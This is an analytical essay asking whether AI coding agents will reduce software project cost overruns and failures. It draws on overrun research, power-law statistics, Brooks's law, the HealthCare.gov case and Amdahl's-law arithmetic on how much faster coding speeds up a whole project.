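# Will AI coding agents change how often software projects overrun and fail?

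## What counts as an overrun or a failure, and how often they happen

A software project builds, replaces or changes a computer system, usually for an agreed sum and by an agreed date. Many projects cost more than planned or finish late, and some produce nothing that anyone uses. Researchers have surveyed the problem since at least the 1980s, and the industry has tried many remedies, from new programming languages to new ways of managing teams. AI systems that write code are the latest possible remedy.

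AI coding agents will probably change how often software projects overrun and fail, but by less than the gain in coding speed suggests. Writing code is only one part of a project, and a cheaper project still overruns if its sponsors lower the estimate by as much as the cost falls. The worst overruns, which pull the average far above the typical case, may arise when trouble in one part of a system spreads to other parts, and faster coding does not obviously prevent that. This answer is tentative, partly because the best records of overruns cover projects that finished by 2014, before developers had these tools.

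### Where AI enters a software project

A project starts from its requirements, which state what the software must do and for whom. Someone estimates the cost and duration, a sponsor approves the money, and developers write the code, test it and put it into use. A developer normally submits a finished change as a pull request, a proposal that needs approval before it joins the team's shared code. Before approval, another person checks the change in a code review.

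An AI coding assistant suggests code while a person writes it. Given a programming task, a coding agent reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. It can then submit a pull request without a person having written any of the code. Both tools affect the writing and testing of code most directly, and requirements, estimates and review less directly.

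### Overrun, cancellation and benefit shortfall

A cost overrun is how much the actual cost exceeds the estimate on which the sponsor approved the project, as a percentage of that estimate. If the sponsor approved $1 million and the project cost $1.5 million, the cost overrun is 50%. A schedule overrun is calculated the same way, using durations instead of costs. Some researchers instead report the ratio of actual to estimated cost, which would be 1.5 in this example.

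Whether or not it overruns, a project fails if its sponsor cancels it before delivery. It can also fail after delivery, if nobody uses the system or the system does not bring the benefit that justified the spending. The benefit shortfall is the gap between the promised benefit and the actual one, as a share of the promised benefit.

Suppose a clinic approves $100,000 and six months for a booking system that should halve missed appointments. If the system costs $130,000 and takes nine months, but the staff use it and missed appointments halve, the project has a cost overrun of 30%, a schedule overrun of 50% and no benefit shortfall, so it succeeded despite overrunning. If the system instead arrives on time and on budget, but the receptionists find it so awkward that they go back to the paper diary, the project has failed without any overrun.

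*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) presents Emirates Bank's new core banking system as a success, even though it overran. The bank began the rebuild in 2007 and then merged with a second bank, which doubled the size of the job. The system went live in November 2009, 18% over the initial cost estimate and 7% late. *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (Project Management Institute, 2026) describes the opposite case, a project that finished on schedule but failed. A German supermarket company spent €500 million on new accounting software, which won industry awards. The company's next chief executive scrapped it after 15 months because it did not suit the way the business worked.

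The share of projects that count as successful depends on how many of their promises they have to meet. Alexander Budzier, a project researcher at Oxford, gave the Project Management Institute figures for more than 22,000 projects. Half came in on budget or better, 8% were both on budget and on time, and about 0.5% met their budget, schedule and promised benefits. These are capital projects from every sector, so the figures are not failure rates for software.

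### How often projects overrun

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) looked at older surveys and found that 60–80% of projects took more effort or time than estimated, with an average overrun of 30–40%. Many of the surveys were small. An average of that size could mean that most projects run moderately over, but later work with larger samples gives a rather different picture.

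Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared budgets with results for 1,471 information technology (IT) projects. Public agencies ran 92% of them, 83% were in the United States, and the average cost was $167 million, so these were mostly big government systems. The mean cost overrun was 27%, which is unremarkable. One project in six, however, had a cost overrun averaging 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Their opening example is the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned to spend less than $5 million on moving its country-by-country systems to a single one. During the switch it could not fill orders and closed its three US distribution centres for a week. It took a charge of $192.5 million against its earnings in 2008. (Most of that sum was presumably damage to the business and not development cost, so it is a poor example of an overrun in the strict sense, though a good one of what a failing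 project can do.)

A year later the same two researchers, Budzier and Flyvbjerg, reported in *Overspend?* (2012) on 1,355 public-sector projects that lasted 35 months on average. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of the projects went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group overran its budget by 130%. Under the bell curve that most risk models assume, more than 99% of projects should have finished between 30% under budget and 25% over.

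Projects that come in under budget in such data may have been run thriftily, or they may have built less than planned. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that about half of the public-sector projects had their budgets cut in the preceding four years, by an average of 75%. A project that spends a quarter of its planned money counts as under budget, but probably few of these projects delivered everything in the original plan.

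Large projects may fall short on value by more than they overrun on budget or time. *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, an older McKinsey study with Oxford, reported that large IT projects ran 45% over budget and 7% over time, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. The value figure is the closest to what the buyer cares about, but it is also the least certain, because benefits are much harder to measure than costs.

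*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest careful study of cost. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from private sources and half from US federal agencies through freedom-of-information requests. The projects were much smaller than those in the earlier samples, with a median estimate of $0.7 million. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%.

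A later note, *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023), gives the counts behind these numbers. Of the 4,677 projects with usable cost data, 1,870 (40%) cost more than their estimate, and 495 (just under 11%) cost more than twice their estimate. The note was needed because the original article put 26.5% of its observations in the extreme group, which is the share among projects that overran, and a reader could easily take it for the share of all projects.

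The sample probably looks better than the industry as a whole, for two reasons. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records and are willing to share them may well manage projects better than the rest. The data also leave out every project that its sponsor terminated. On the other hand, a ratio gives a tiny project the same weight as a huge one. In the most extreme case, a small customization job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, about 280 times its estimate.

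Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the size of cost overruns over the 13 years they covered, although programming tools improved a good deal in that time. This is weak evidence about coding agents, which change the work far more than earlier tools did, but it is a reason not to assume that better tools automatically make overruns smaller.

### What a power law does to the average

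The mean is 1.8 while the median is 1.0 because a minority of projects overrun enormously. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law describes the tail of their data well. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of an overrun divides its frequency by the same factor, however large the overrun already is.

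For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted law is

share costing more than x times the estimate = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

The risk falls slowly as the size of the overrun increases. Among projects that have already exceeded twice their estimate, about 41% go on to exceed four times their estimate, 16% exceed eight times and 5% exceed twenty times. Each doubling of the threshold removes about 59% of the remaining projects. If overruns followed a bell curve, each doubling would remove a larger share than the last, and soon almost no projects would be left.

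Researchers usually quote a power law's exponent as α, which is one more than the exponent in the formula above, so here α is 2.3. A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 2, and a finite variance only if α is above 3, so this one has a finite mean but infinite variance. The mean for projects in the tail is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7 times the estimate. Since 11% of all projects are in the tail, they contribute about 0.9 to the overall mean ratio of 1.8, which is about half.

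When the variance is infinite, the average overrun in a sample settles slowly as the sample grows, because a single new disaster can move it. The expected largest overrun grows with the number of projects to the power 0.77, so a sample ten times as large should contain a worst case about six times as bad. If a company compared its mean overrun on fifty projects before it adopted coding agents with its mean on fifty projects afterwards, the difference would depend mostly on whether a disaster happened to fall in one period or the other. The median overrun and the share of projects that overrun by more than some threshold are much safer measures.

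Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist. They base this on the upper part of the tail, where fits starting anywhere from about 7 to 19 times the estimate give an α below 2. Their claim seems to describe the fitted curve more than real projects. Relatively few projects are that extreme, so α is uncertain there. No sponsor has unlimited money, so real overruns also have a ceiling, though nobody knows where it is. The weaker claim, that the average is unstable and a bad guide to risk, is well supported. The power law also fitted significantly better than a lognormal curve, the usual alternative with a thinner tail.

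Delays of many times the planned duration happen, but they are much rarer than cost overruns of the same proportion. For the 962 projects with data on duration, the fitted α was 3.3, which is high enough for a finite variance.

### A simulation of one faulty component

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that overruns follow a power law because the parts of a system depend on each other. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many stands of trees touch each other. They used a computer simulation to test whether such dependence could produce a power law.

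Each simulated project had 300 components, close to the 273 applications that an earlier researcher had counted in the investment-banking division of a European bank. Each component was supposed to cost one unit, for a project total of 300. The program linked components at random. Of the 300, 148 had no links through which trouble could spread, 150 could each pass trouble to between one and five others, one could affect 25 others, and one could affect 75.

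In every run, the program picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. It then added the same overrun to every component linked to the first, then to every component linked to those, and so on until there were no more linked components. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times and recorded the total cost divided by 300.

If a fault adds 140 units to a component with no onward links, the project costs 440 units instead of 300, an overrun of 47%. If the same fault strikes the component with 75 links, at least 76 components go over by 140 units each, and the project costs more than 36 times its estimate. Even the largest possible fault in an isolated component brings the total to only 580 units, less than double the estimate, so every severe overrun in this model comes from a fault that spreads to other components.

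The results fitted a power law with an α of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data, although each individual fault came from an even distribution with no fat tail. So dependence between components is enough to produce the pattern, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not tested empirically whether it does so in real projects.

The model also badly overshoots the scale of real overruns, although it matches the shape of the data. The simulated tail begins at about 29 times the estimate, while the real one begins at 2. This is partly because the researchers allowed a single component to reach the worst overrun of any whole project in their data, 280. In the model, nobody steps in to contain a fault. The researchers suggest that intervention by managers may not achieve much, since the model and data look comparable without it. That inference looks too strong given the difference in scale,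 which could equally mean that managers stop most cascades early.

Coding agents that make each component cheaper to write would lower the cost of a project without changing the links between components. If the mechanism is even partly right, agents could also make extreme overruns rarer by finding and fixing faults before they spread, or by helping teams build with fewer links.

### Cancelled projects and the dispute over the CHAOS reports

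The cost ratios above leave out cancelled projects, some of which were very large. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* (2005), the US Federal Aviation Administration began to look into replacing its air-traffic-control system in 1981 and gave up in 1994, after spending more than $2.6 billion. In Britain, the Benefits Agency and the Post Office awarded a £1 billion contract in 1996 to change how 17 million people received their benefits. They abandoned it three years later with the software unfinished, according to Budzier and Flyvbjerg.

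IEEE Spectrum used 5% as a conservative rate for projects abandoned before or shortly after delivery, though this is closer to an assumption than a measurement. Most people quote a far higher figure from the Standish Group, a US research company that has published its CHAOS reports since 1994. Standish calls a project successful if it finishes on time, on budget and with all the specified features. A project that finishes but misses any of these is "challenged", and one that the customer cancels or never uses has failed. The 1994 report put the success rate at 16% and the average cost overrun at 189%.

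Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could not determine what Standish's 189% figure meant. Standish's publications described it in three incompatible ways: the overrun on challenged projects, the overrun on challenged and cancelled projects together, and the final cost relative to the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. A recalculation from Standish's own breakdown gave an overrun close to 89%. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found overruns of 33% or 34%.

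The choice of projects was also a problem. Standish said it had asked IT executives to "share failure stories", which does not produce a representative sample. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it selected projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. Jørgensen and Moløkken added that none of this proves the figure wrong.

Standish's later reports make the 1994 number even harder to believe. The average overrun they reported fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% by 2002. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, told InfoQ that the early shifts had worried the company too, and that it held back the 1996 survey while it investigated. He attributed the shifts to real changes in how people developed software. Jørgensen and Moløkken thought it more likely that the later samples contained fewer projects chosen because they were disasters.

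*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) criticized the Chaos Report's definitions of success and failure. It applied them to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting success rates did not reflect what had happened in those organizations. The definitions judge a project only by how well it matched its estimates of cost, time and features, not by how useful it was. They also count finishing far below the estimate as success, so a department can raise its score by padding every estimate. Averaging across organizations then mixes padded estimates with optimistic ones in unknown proportions.

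Arcidiacono (2026), in *Comparative research on IT project failure rates*, still repeats Standish's CHAOS figures for 2020–2024: 31% of projects successful, 50% challenged and 19% failed, nearly the same as for 2015–2017. The 19% failure rate itself deserves little weight. The lack of change is mildly interesting if Standish's methods stayed constant, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

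There is little other recent evidence. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 24 business IT programs at the Department of Defense. Since January 2023, 12 had reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million, and seven had reported delays, with a median of 15 months. These are changes over about two years in programs chosen for review, so they are weak evidence of final overruns across the industry. Robert Charette, a risk consultant who has written about software failure for decades, judged in 2025 that success rates had "not markedly improved in the past two decades" (quoted in Nielsen 2025, *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*). For software built largely by coding agents, there is no base rate as good as the 2022 study's.

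### Failure rates for AI projects

Two often-quoted numbers do not fill that gap, although they seem to. One is that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. People often attribute it to the research institute RAND, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* makes clear that RAND was citing other people's research. RAND itself interviewed 65 experts about the causes of failure, who cited problems such as missing training data and models that solved the wrong problem.

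The other number, 95%, comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project on companies that were trying out generative AI. It is the share of pilots that had no measurable effect on profit, which is a strict test for an early trial. Both figures concern organizations that build an AI model or bring AI into their business. Neither measures how likely an ordinary software project, such as a payroll system written with a coding agent, is to come in late, go over budget or end up unused.

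## What causes overruns: coding, requirements, estimates and coordination

A software project can overrun because the coding takes longer than expected, because the requirements were wrong, missing or changing, because the estimate was too low, or because people coordinated badly. How much coding agents can reduce overruns depends largely on how much of the overrun comes from the coding itself. Coding probably accounts for a minority of it, at least on large projects, although the evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on how often projects overrun.

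### How researchers find causes

Most of what people believe about the causes of overruns comes from asking managers after a project has finished. In the 1990s, Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad surveyed information-systems managers about inaccurate estimates, and the managers ranked frequent change requests from users as the top cause. They may have been right, but managers have a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the customer. Surveys like this also rarely check whether users asked for as many changes on projects that finished on time.

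Magne Jørgensen, who questioned the CHAOS figures, and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold studied the reasons for estimation error at one software company in 2004. They interviewed the staff responsible for estimates, collected written reports on 68 completed projects, and analysed the same projects statistically. The reasons they found depended on the method and on whom they asked. People tended to blame bad estimates on things outside their control and to credit good ones to their own skill. Emails and status reports written during a project are better evidence than memories, but few researchers get access to them.

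### How much of the work is coding

Surveys give widely different estimates of how much time developers spend writing code. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in the United States and India how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. The 484 respondents reported spending about 11% of their time on coding, 12% on meetings and communication, 9% on debugging, 6% on design and 5% on code review. They said they would ideally have spent 20% on coding. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and a security push at Microsoft at the time may have displaced some ordinary coding.

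*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying coding agents with a company's internal knowledge, cites two larger industry surveys, by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, that both put coding at 16% of developers' working time. It also cites a survey of 24,534 developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 46% said they spent more than 60% of their working time on coding. Most of this difference seems to come from how the surveys defined coding. JetBrains included debugging and refactoring (tidying up code without changing what it does), while the Microsoft survey listed both separately.

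The share of developers' time spent coding depends on whether debugging and testing count as coding. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. These add up to 53%, close to the "about half" that Bain & Company's *Beyond Code Generation* (2024) gives for writing and testing code.

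An agent could save more time than these shares suggest, because it could also cut some of the time developers spend understanding existing code. Xia and colleagues, also cited in *Knowledge Activation*, observed 78 professional developers for 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of that time on this task. The shares may also be going out of date. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 81% of developers said they spent less time writing code when using an assistant, and reviewing code was the only task that took them more time.

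A project also includes work by people other than developers, such as managers, customers and people who buy and install equipment. Bain & Company's *Technology Report* puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the time from first idea to launch. For US military software, *Software Development Phasing & Schedule Growth Analysis* (Long, 2022) used 1,128 project reports and recommended planning on roughly a third of the effort for requirements and design, a third for coding, and a third for testing and integration.

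Figures for whole projects are based on little data. In 2017 The Shape of Code's *Huge effort data-set for project phases* described a new collection of 2,570 small projects as about ten times larger than all the public data on effort by phase combined. Most such figures also rely on the assumption, pointed out by Zelkowitz (1988), that all work done during the coding phase is coding. In practice developers keep redesigning while they code, so the coding phase probably includes a good deal of other work.

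If writing and testing code takes a third of a project's effort, eliminating that work would still leave two thirds. But an activity's share of the effort doesn't determine its share of the overrun, since even an activity that takes half the effort causes no overrun if the team estimates it correctly.

Long compared initial and final reports for 308 projects. The median growth was 33% in effort and 37% in the amount of code. This similar growth suggests that the projects overran mainly because they needed more software than anyone had planned for, since effort should have grown faster than code if developers had simply worked more slowly than planned. The comparison is rough, because contractors entered the data inconsistently and the averages (113% for effort and 136% for code) are far above the medians.

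### Requirements that are wrong, missing or late

A project can need more code than planned because its requirements grew or because nobody understood them at the start. Long found that projects with above-average delays spent 21% of their effort on requirements and design, while projects that finished on time or early spent 32%. He recommends spending more than 30%.

The comparison supports that advice less strongly than it seems to, though the advice may still be sound. Suppose a project spends 32% of its planned effort on requirements and design, as intended, and then runs 52% over budget, all in the later phases. The early work is now 32/152 of the total, or 21%. An overrun in the later phases could therefore produce the same difference even if more early work would not have prevented it.

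Software engineers have long believed that a requirements error costs more to fix the later they find it. In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Daniel Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, collected estimates of this increase from 1981 onwards. His sources include a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm, trade articles by Johanna Rothman and Steve Pavlina, and Langenfeld and colleagues' study of a five-year automotive project at Bosch. The table gives the cost of fixing a requirements error at each stage, relative to fixing it while the team is writing the requirements.

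| Source | Requirements | Design | Coding | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, 1981 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Rothman, 2002 | 1 | 20 | 45 | 250 |
| Pavlina, 2003 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Median of nine estimates, 1981–2003 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Langenfeld and colleagues, 2016 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Some of the older numbers have doubtful origins. Berry found many references to a study by IBM's System Science Institute, all with identical figures, but he could not find the study. He traced the references to a 1992 textbook, which credits IBM course notes from 1981. Pavlina's powers of ten look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. There is also a selection problem, because the errors that survive until testing may be the ones that were always hard to fix.

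Later research suggests a smaller effect. At Bosch, the increase was about sevenfold by the testing stage. Tim Menzies and colleagues (2016) examined 171 projects and found that errors did not consistently take much more effort to fix later. Late discovery probably does raise costs on some projects, but a factor of fifty is too high to use for planning.

*The 2× Rework Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a first measurement for coding agents, from a study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues of 3,553 real sessions between people and agents. When a user stated a requirement only after the agent had started editing, the resulting rework cost about twice as much as comparable edits that did not come from a new requirement. That multiple is smaller than the old figures, but the two are not directly comparable, because a session is much shorter than a project and a late requirement has had little time to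 affect contracts, training or other teams' code.

### Berry's argument about AI-written code

Berry uses the old cost figures to argue that AI may make programming more expensive. He starts with a boss who tells the programmers to begin while he finds out what the customer wants. When Berry asks his students, many of whom have worked in industry, how much code they had to change after such a start, most answers fall between 10% and 40%. He assumes 10%, and takes from the median row of his table that correcting code costs ten times as much as writing it properly. If the early code cost C, the total is then

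C + 10 × 0.1 × C = 2C

and the head start has doubled the cost.

The table does not support this calculation, because its unit is the cost of fixing an error during the requirements stage, not the cost of writing the code. Correcting a sentence in a requirements document might take ten minutes, and ten times that is still under two hours. The students' answers are decent informal evidence that code written too early needs changing, but they do not show that the changes double its cost.

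Berry then applies the factor of ten to AI. Early studies found that about a quarter of the code ChatGPT wrote was wrong, so he estimates that correcting it should cost 2.5 times as much as writing everything by hand. He expects the true figure to be higher, because the old data come from people fixing code they or their teammates had written. Someone correcting an AI system's code has to study it first, without knowing where the faults are or whether there are any.

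The point about unfamiliar code is sound, but the figure of 2.5 is not credible. The factor of ten applies to requirements errors that survive into a later stage, whereas many of ChatGPT's errors were ordinary coding mistakes that a test can expose in minutes. Berry also assumes that a person corrects the errors, but coding agents now run the tests and fix many of their own mistakes. He calls his conclusion a hypothesis and says it is hard to test, because an experiment short enough to recruit volunteers would use programs too small to resemble industrial ones, and no company will pay to build the same large system several times.

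His worry about the boss still holds despite these objections. A team with a coding agent can build the wrong system faster than before. But Berry also advises teams to throw away code based on wrong requirements and start again, and complains that no manager will agree to it. Managers might agree more readily if the code had taken a few days to write instead of a few months.

### Estimates that are too low from the start

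Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have usually run late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days on average. The usual explanation is that people imagine the steps of the task and neglect the record of similar tasks, which reflects delays they cannot foresee individually.

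Jørgensen's research suggests that software estimates are noisy as well as optimistic. He and Stein Grimstad asked seven experienced professionals to estimate 60 tasks over three months, without telling them that six of the tasks appeared twice. The same person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. In other work, he found that when developers are 90% sure that the effort will fall within some range, it does so only about 60–70% of the time. He and Dag Sjøberg also showed that estimates shift towards a customer's stated expectation, even after the estimators are told that the customer knows nothing about the likely effort.

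Random errors in estimates can cause overruns on their own when customers choose the cheapest bid. Suppose five companies bid their honest estimates for a job that will cost $1 million. The estimates are correct on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%. The lowest bid will average about $650,000. If the customer accepts a bid of that size, the project will overrun by about 54%. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Jørgensen considers the focus on low prices a major reason for software overruns.

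Some low estimates are deliberate. A supplier may bid low to win the contract and expect to earn the money back on later changes, and an official may understate a cost to get a project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl argued in 2002 that this happens in transport. Nine in ten of the 258 projects they studied cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years, which is hard to explain if the errors were honest. But this is indirect evidence of intent, and it concerns roads and railways. It is unclear how common deliberate underbidding is in software.

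Faster coding does not correct any of these habits.

### Coordination and Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew on that experience for his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. The book's best-known claim, now called Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the system. Someone also has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

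A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. A team of 4 has 6 pairs and a team of 10 has 45, so a team two and a half times as large has seven and a half times as many pairs. If each pair meets for half an hour a week, the team of 4 spends 6 person-hours a week in these meetings and the team of 10 spends 45, which is more than one member's entire working week.

The formula gives an upper limit. Managers divide large projects into small teams so that most people never need to talk to most others. Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous simplification, and he based it on his experience, not a systematic study. Still, his basic point seems right for software whose parts depend closely on each other, like the linked components in the simulation of cost overruns.

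### Brooks's essential and accidental difficulties

In a 1986 essay, *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in working out what the software must do in every case and how its parts should fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Better tools remove only accidental difficulty, so they can make a team ten times as productive only if accidental difficulty takes up more than nine-tenths of its effort. Brooks thought earlier tools had already reduced it below that share. In *Sixty years of learning the same lesson*, Bowley makes a similar argument about generative AI, that code has long been fairly easy to produce and deciding what to build is harder.

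One objection is that this underrates quick experiments. People often find out what they want only when they try something that works. If a team can build three versions of a booking system in a week and let the receptionists choose, faster coding has made the requirements easier to get right, which Brooks treats as a separate problem. In the same essay, Brooks recommends building rapid prototypes and growing software in small steps, so the objection weakens his sharp division between the two kinds of difficulty more than his practical advice.

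Cheap experiments work best when users are available and a mistake does little harm. They help less when the customer has not yet decided what it wants, or when faults can appear only once millions of people depend on the system, both of which were true of HealthCare.gov.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government's website for buying private health insurance. It opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. Only six people managed to choose a plan on the first day. HHS OIG (2016), a case study by the inspector general of the US health department, describes what went wrong. The investigators interviewed 86 people afterwards, so those accounts are subject to hindsight, but they also searched about 2.5 million documents from the time.

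The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), first valued its six main contracts at $464 million. By early 2014 the figure had risen 78%, to $824 million. Some of the increase came from work CMS added, so not all of it is strictly an overrun.

Late requirements caused much of the trouble. The developers started before CMS had decided what the site should do. The regulations took longer to write than expected, and work on them slowed further while the Supreme Court considered whether the health-insurance law was constitutional. Until January 2013, nine months before launch, CMS did not know how many states would use the federal site rather than build their own. It was still settling some insurance rules in June. CGI Federal, the contractor for the core of the site, had warned in its weekly reports since February 2012 that late requirements were delaying the work.

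Coordination was at least as bad. When investigators asked who had led the project, staff named four different divisions and several posts that had been vacant. CMS had spread the work over 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to an inspector general's summary reproduced by beSpacific. The company that built the log-in system did not know that every visitor would have to use it, so it planned for too few users. CMS received 18 written warnings in the two years to July 2013 and did little about them. Two months before launch, it added 60 technical staff to the 51 already on the project. Some of those involved felt this was too late because the newcomers had so much to learn, as Brooks would have predicted.

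In 2010 a small team built a simpler site, where people could browse insurance plans but not buy them, in three months for about $17 million. Staff told HHS OIG that the ease of this first job may have led them to underestimate the second, a version of the planning fallacy.

But the coding was poor too. A fairly simple account-creation tool was due in July 2013, and a week after the deadline it still had 105 defects. Some operations that should have needed one or two requests to the database made more than 100. CGI Federal had little experience with the type of database CMS told it to use. Parts of the site arrived so late that nobody tested the whole system end to end.

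Coding agents might have removed many of these last delays. They could have helped developers with the unfamiliar database, corrected defects sooner and left more time for testing. They might even have let CMS wait for firmer requirements before it built anything. However, CGI Federal already used a tool that generated code for an estimated 60–70% of the build. The CMS official who monitored the contract thought this was among the biggest causes of the coding problems, partly because the code was hard to change when late requests came in. The comparison with coding agents is imperfect because they can edit existing code, but the official also complained that CGI Federal had not properly coordinated the generated code with the code that people wrote.

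Faster coding would not have brought forward the court's ruling, the states' decisions or the insurance rules. It also would not have put someone in charge or given the log-in company an estimate of how many visitors to expect. These problems took up much of the three and a half years between the law and the launch, which is why so much of the coding was rushed at the end.

The repair took about two months. In early November the site was working 42% of the time, and by the end of the month more than 90%. CMS again added people to a late project, which on a simple reading of Brooks's law should have made matters worse. This time it also appointed a clear leader, brought policy and technical staff together, and paid one contractor to coordinate the others. The team corrected the existing code instead of starting again. A CMS official told HHS OIG that the agency had needed "an organizational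 surge" and not a technological one. That probably understates the technical work a little, since the rescue also brought in some exceptionally good engineers, who spent those weeks fixing a lot of bad code with the existing staff.

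## How faster coding changes duration, overruns and estimates

Coding agents can make a project shorter and cheaper without making it more likely to meet its budget. How much time they save depends on how much of the project is coding. Whether the project overruns also depends on how much planners cut the estimate to reflect the expected speedup, and they can easily cut it too far.

### The limit on total speedup

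Suppose coding makes up a share p of all the work in a project, and an agent makes coding s times as fast. If the whole project would have taken 1 unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − p and the coding now takes p/s. The overall speedup is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

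If coding is 30% of the work, making it three times faster cuts the total time by 20%, an overall speedup of 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25x. Infinitely fast coding would cut the total time by 30%, a speedup of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43x.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 3x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.11x | 1.16x | 1.18x |
| 30% | 1.25x | 1.37x | 1.43x |
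| 50% | 1.50x | 1.82x | 2.00x |

Tripling the speed of half the work saves more time than eliminating 30% of the work. So what counts as coding, which is still unsettled, matters more here than the agent's exact speed.

The formula assumes that the agent speeds up only coding, but agents also read existing code, write tests and draft documents. If coding is 30% of the work and goes three times as fast, and another 30% goes 1.5 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7 of the original. That is a 1.43x speedup, the same as from eliminating coding altogether. Modest speedups in several activities can therefore save as much time as a very large speedup in one.

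It also assumes that the other work does not grow. If people spend an extra 10 person-weeks checking the agent's code on a 100-person-week project, the speedup drops from 1.25x to 1.11x, and at 20 extra person-weeks it disappears. Estimates of time saved can easily miss this extra work. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its AI model Claude estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations. The estimate was about 80% per task, a fivefold speedup, but it left out any time people spent checking or refining the work after the conversation ended. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also warns that the tasks AI speeds up least may become bottlenecks.

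The formula uses a fixed share p, but that share shrinks as coding gets faster. After a threefold speedup, coding makes up only 12.5% of the shortened project, so tripling coding speed again reduces the project's duration by only 8%. Teams may also respond to faster coding by writing more code, in which case the project may not get shorter.

Finally, the formula adds up work as if no tasks overlapped. This is fine for counting person-weeks, but the finishing date depends on which tasks have to wait for others. Suppose a team takes 12 weeks to write a billing system while the customer takes 16 weeks to clean up its old records, and testing needs both. Faster coding would not make the launch any earlier. But if everyone spends six months of a ten-month project waiting for code, tripling the speed of coding cuts the project to six months, a speedup of 1.67x, even if programmers account for only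 a small part of the payroll.

### Why a shorter project need not overrun less

An overrun is the amount by which actual effort exceeds the estimate, and faster coding can change both. Suppose planners estimate a project at 100 person-weeks, 30 for coding and 70 for everything else, and it takes 130, a 30% overrun. If an agent makes coding three times as fast, the planned coding shrinks to 10 person-weeks, and planners who count on this will estimate 80.

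If none of the 30 extra person-weeks were coding, the agent does not reduce them. The project takes 110 person-weeks against an estimate of 80, and the overrun rises to 37.5%. If all 30 were coding, the agent cuts them to 10, and the overrun falls to 12.5%.

| Case | Estimate | Actual | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Planners expect 3x and get it; extra work is all coding | 80 | 90 | 12.5% |
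| Planners expect 3x and get it; extra work is not coding | 80 | 110 | 37.5% |
| Planners leave the estimate alone and get 3x; extra work is not coding | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Planners expect 3x and get 1.2x; extra work is not coding | 80 | 125 | 56% |

In the last case, the planned coding takes 25 person-weeks instead of the estimated 10, in addition to the 30 extra person-weeks. This case is the main concern because developers often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

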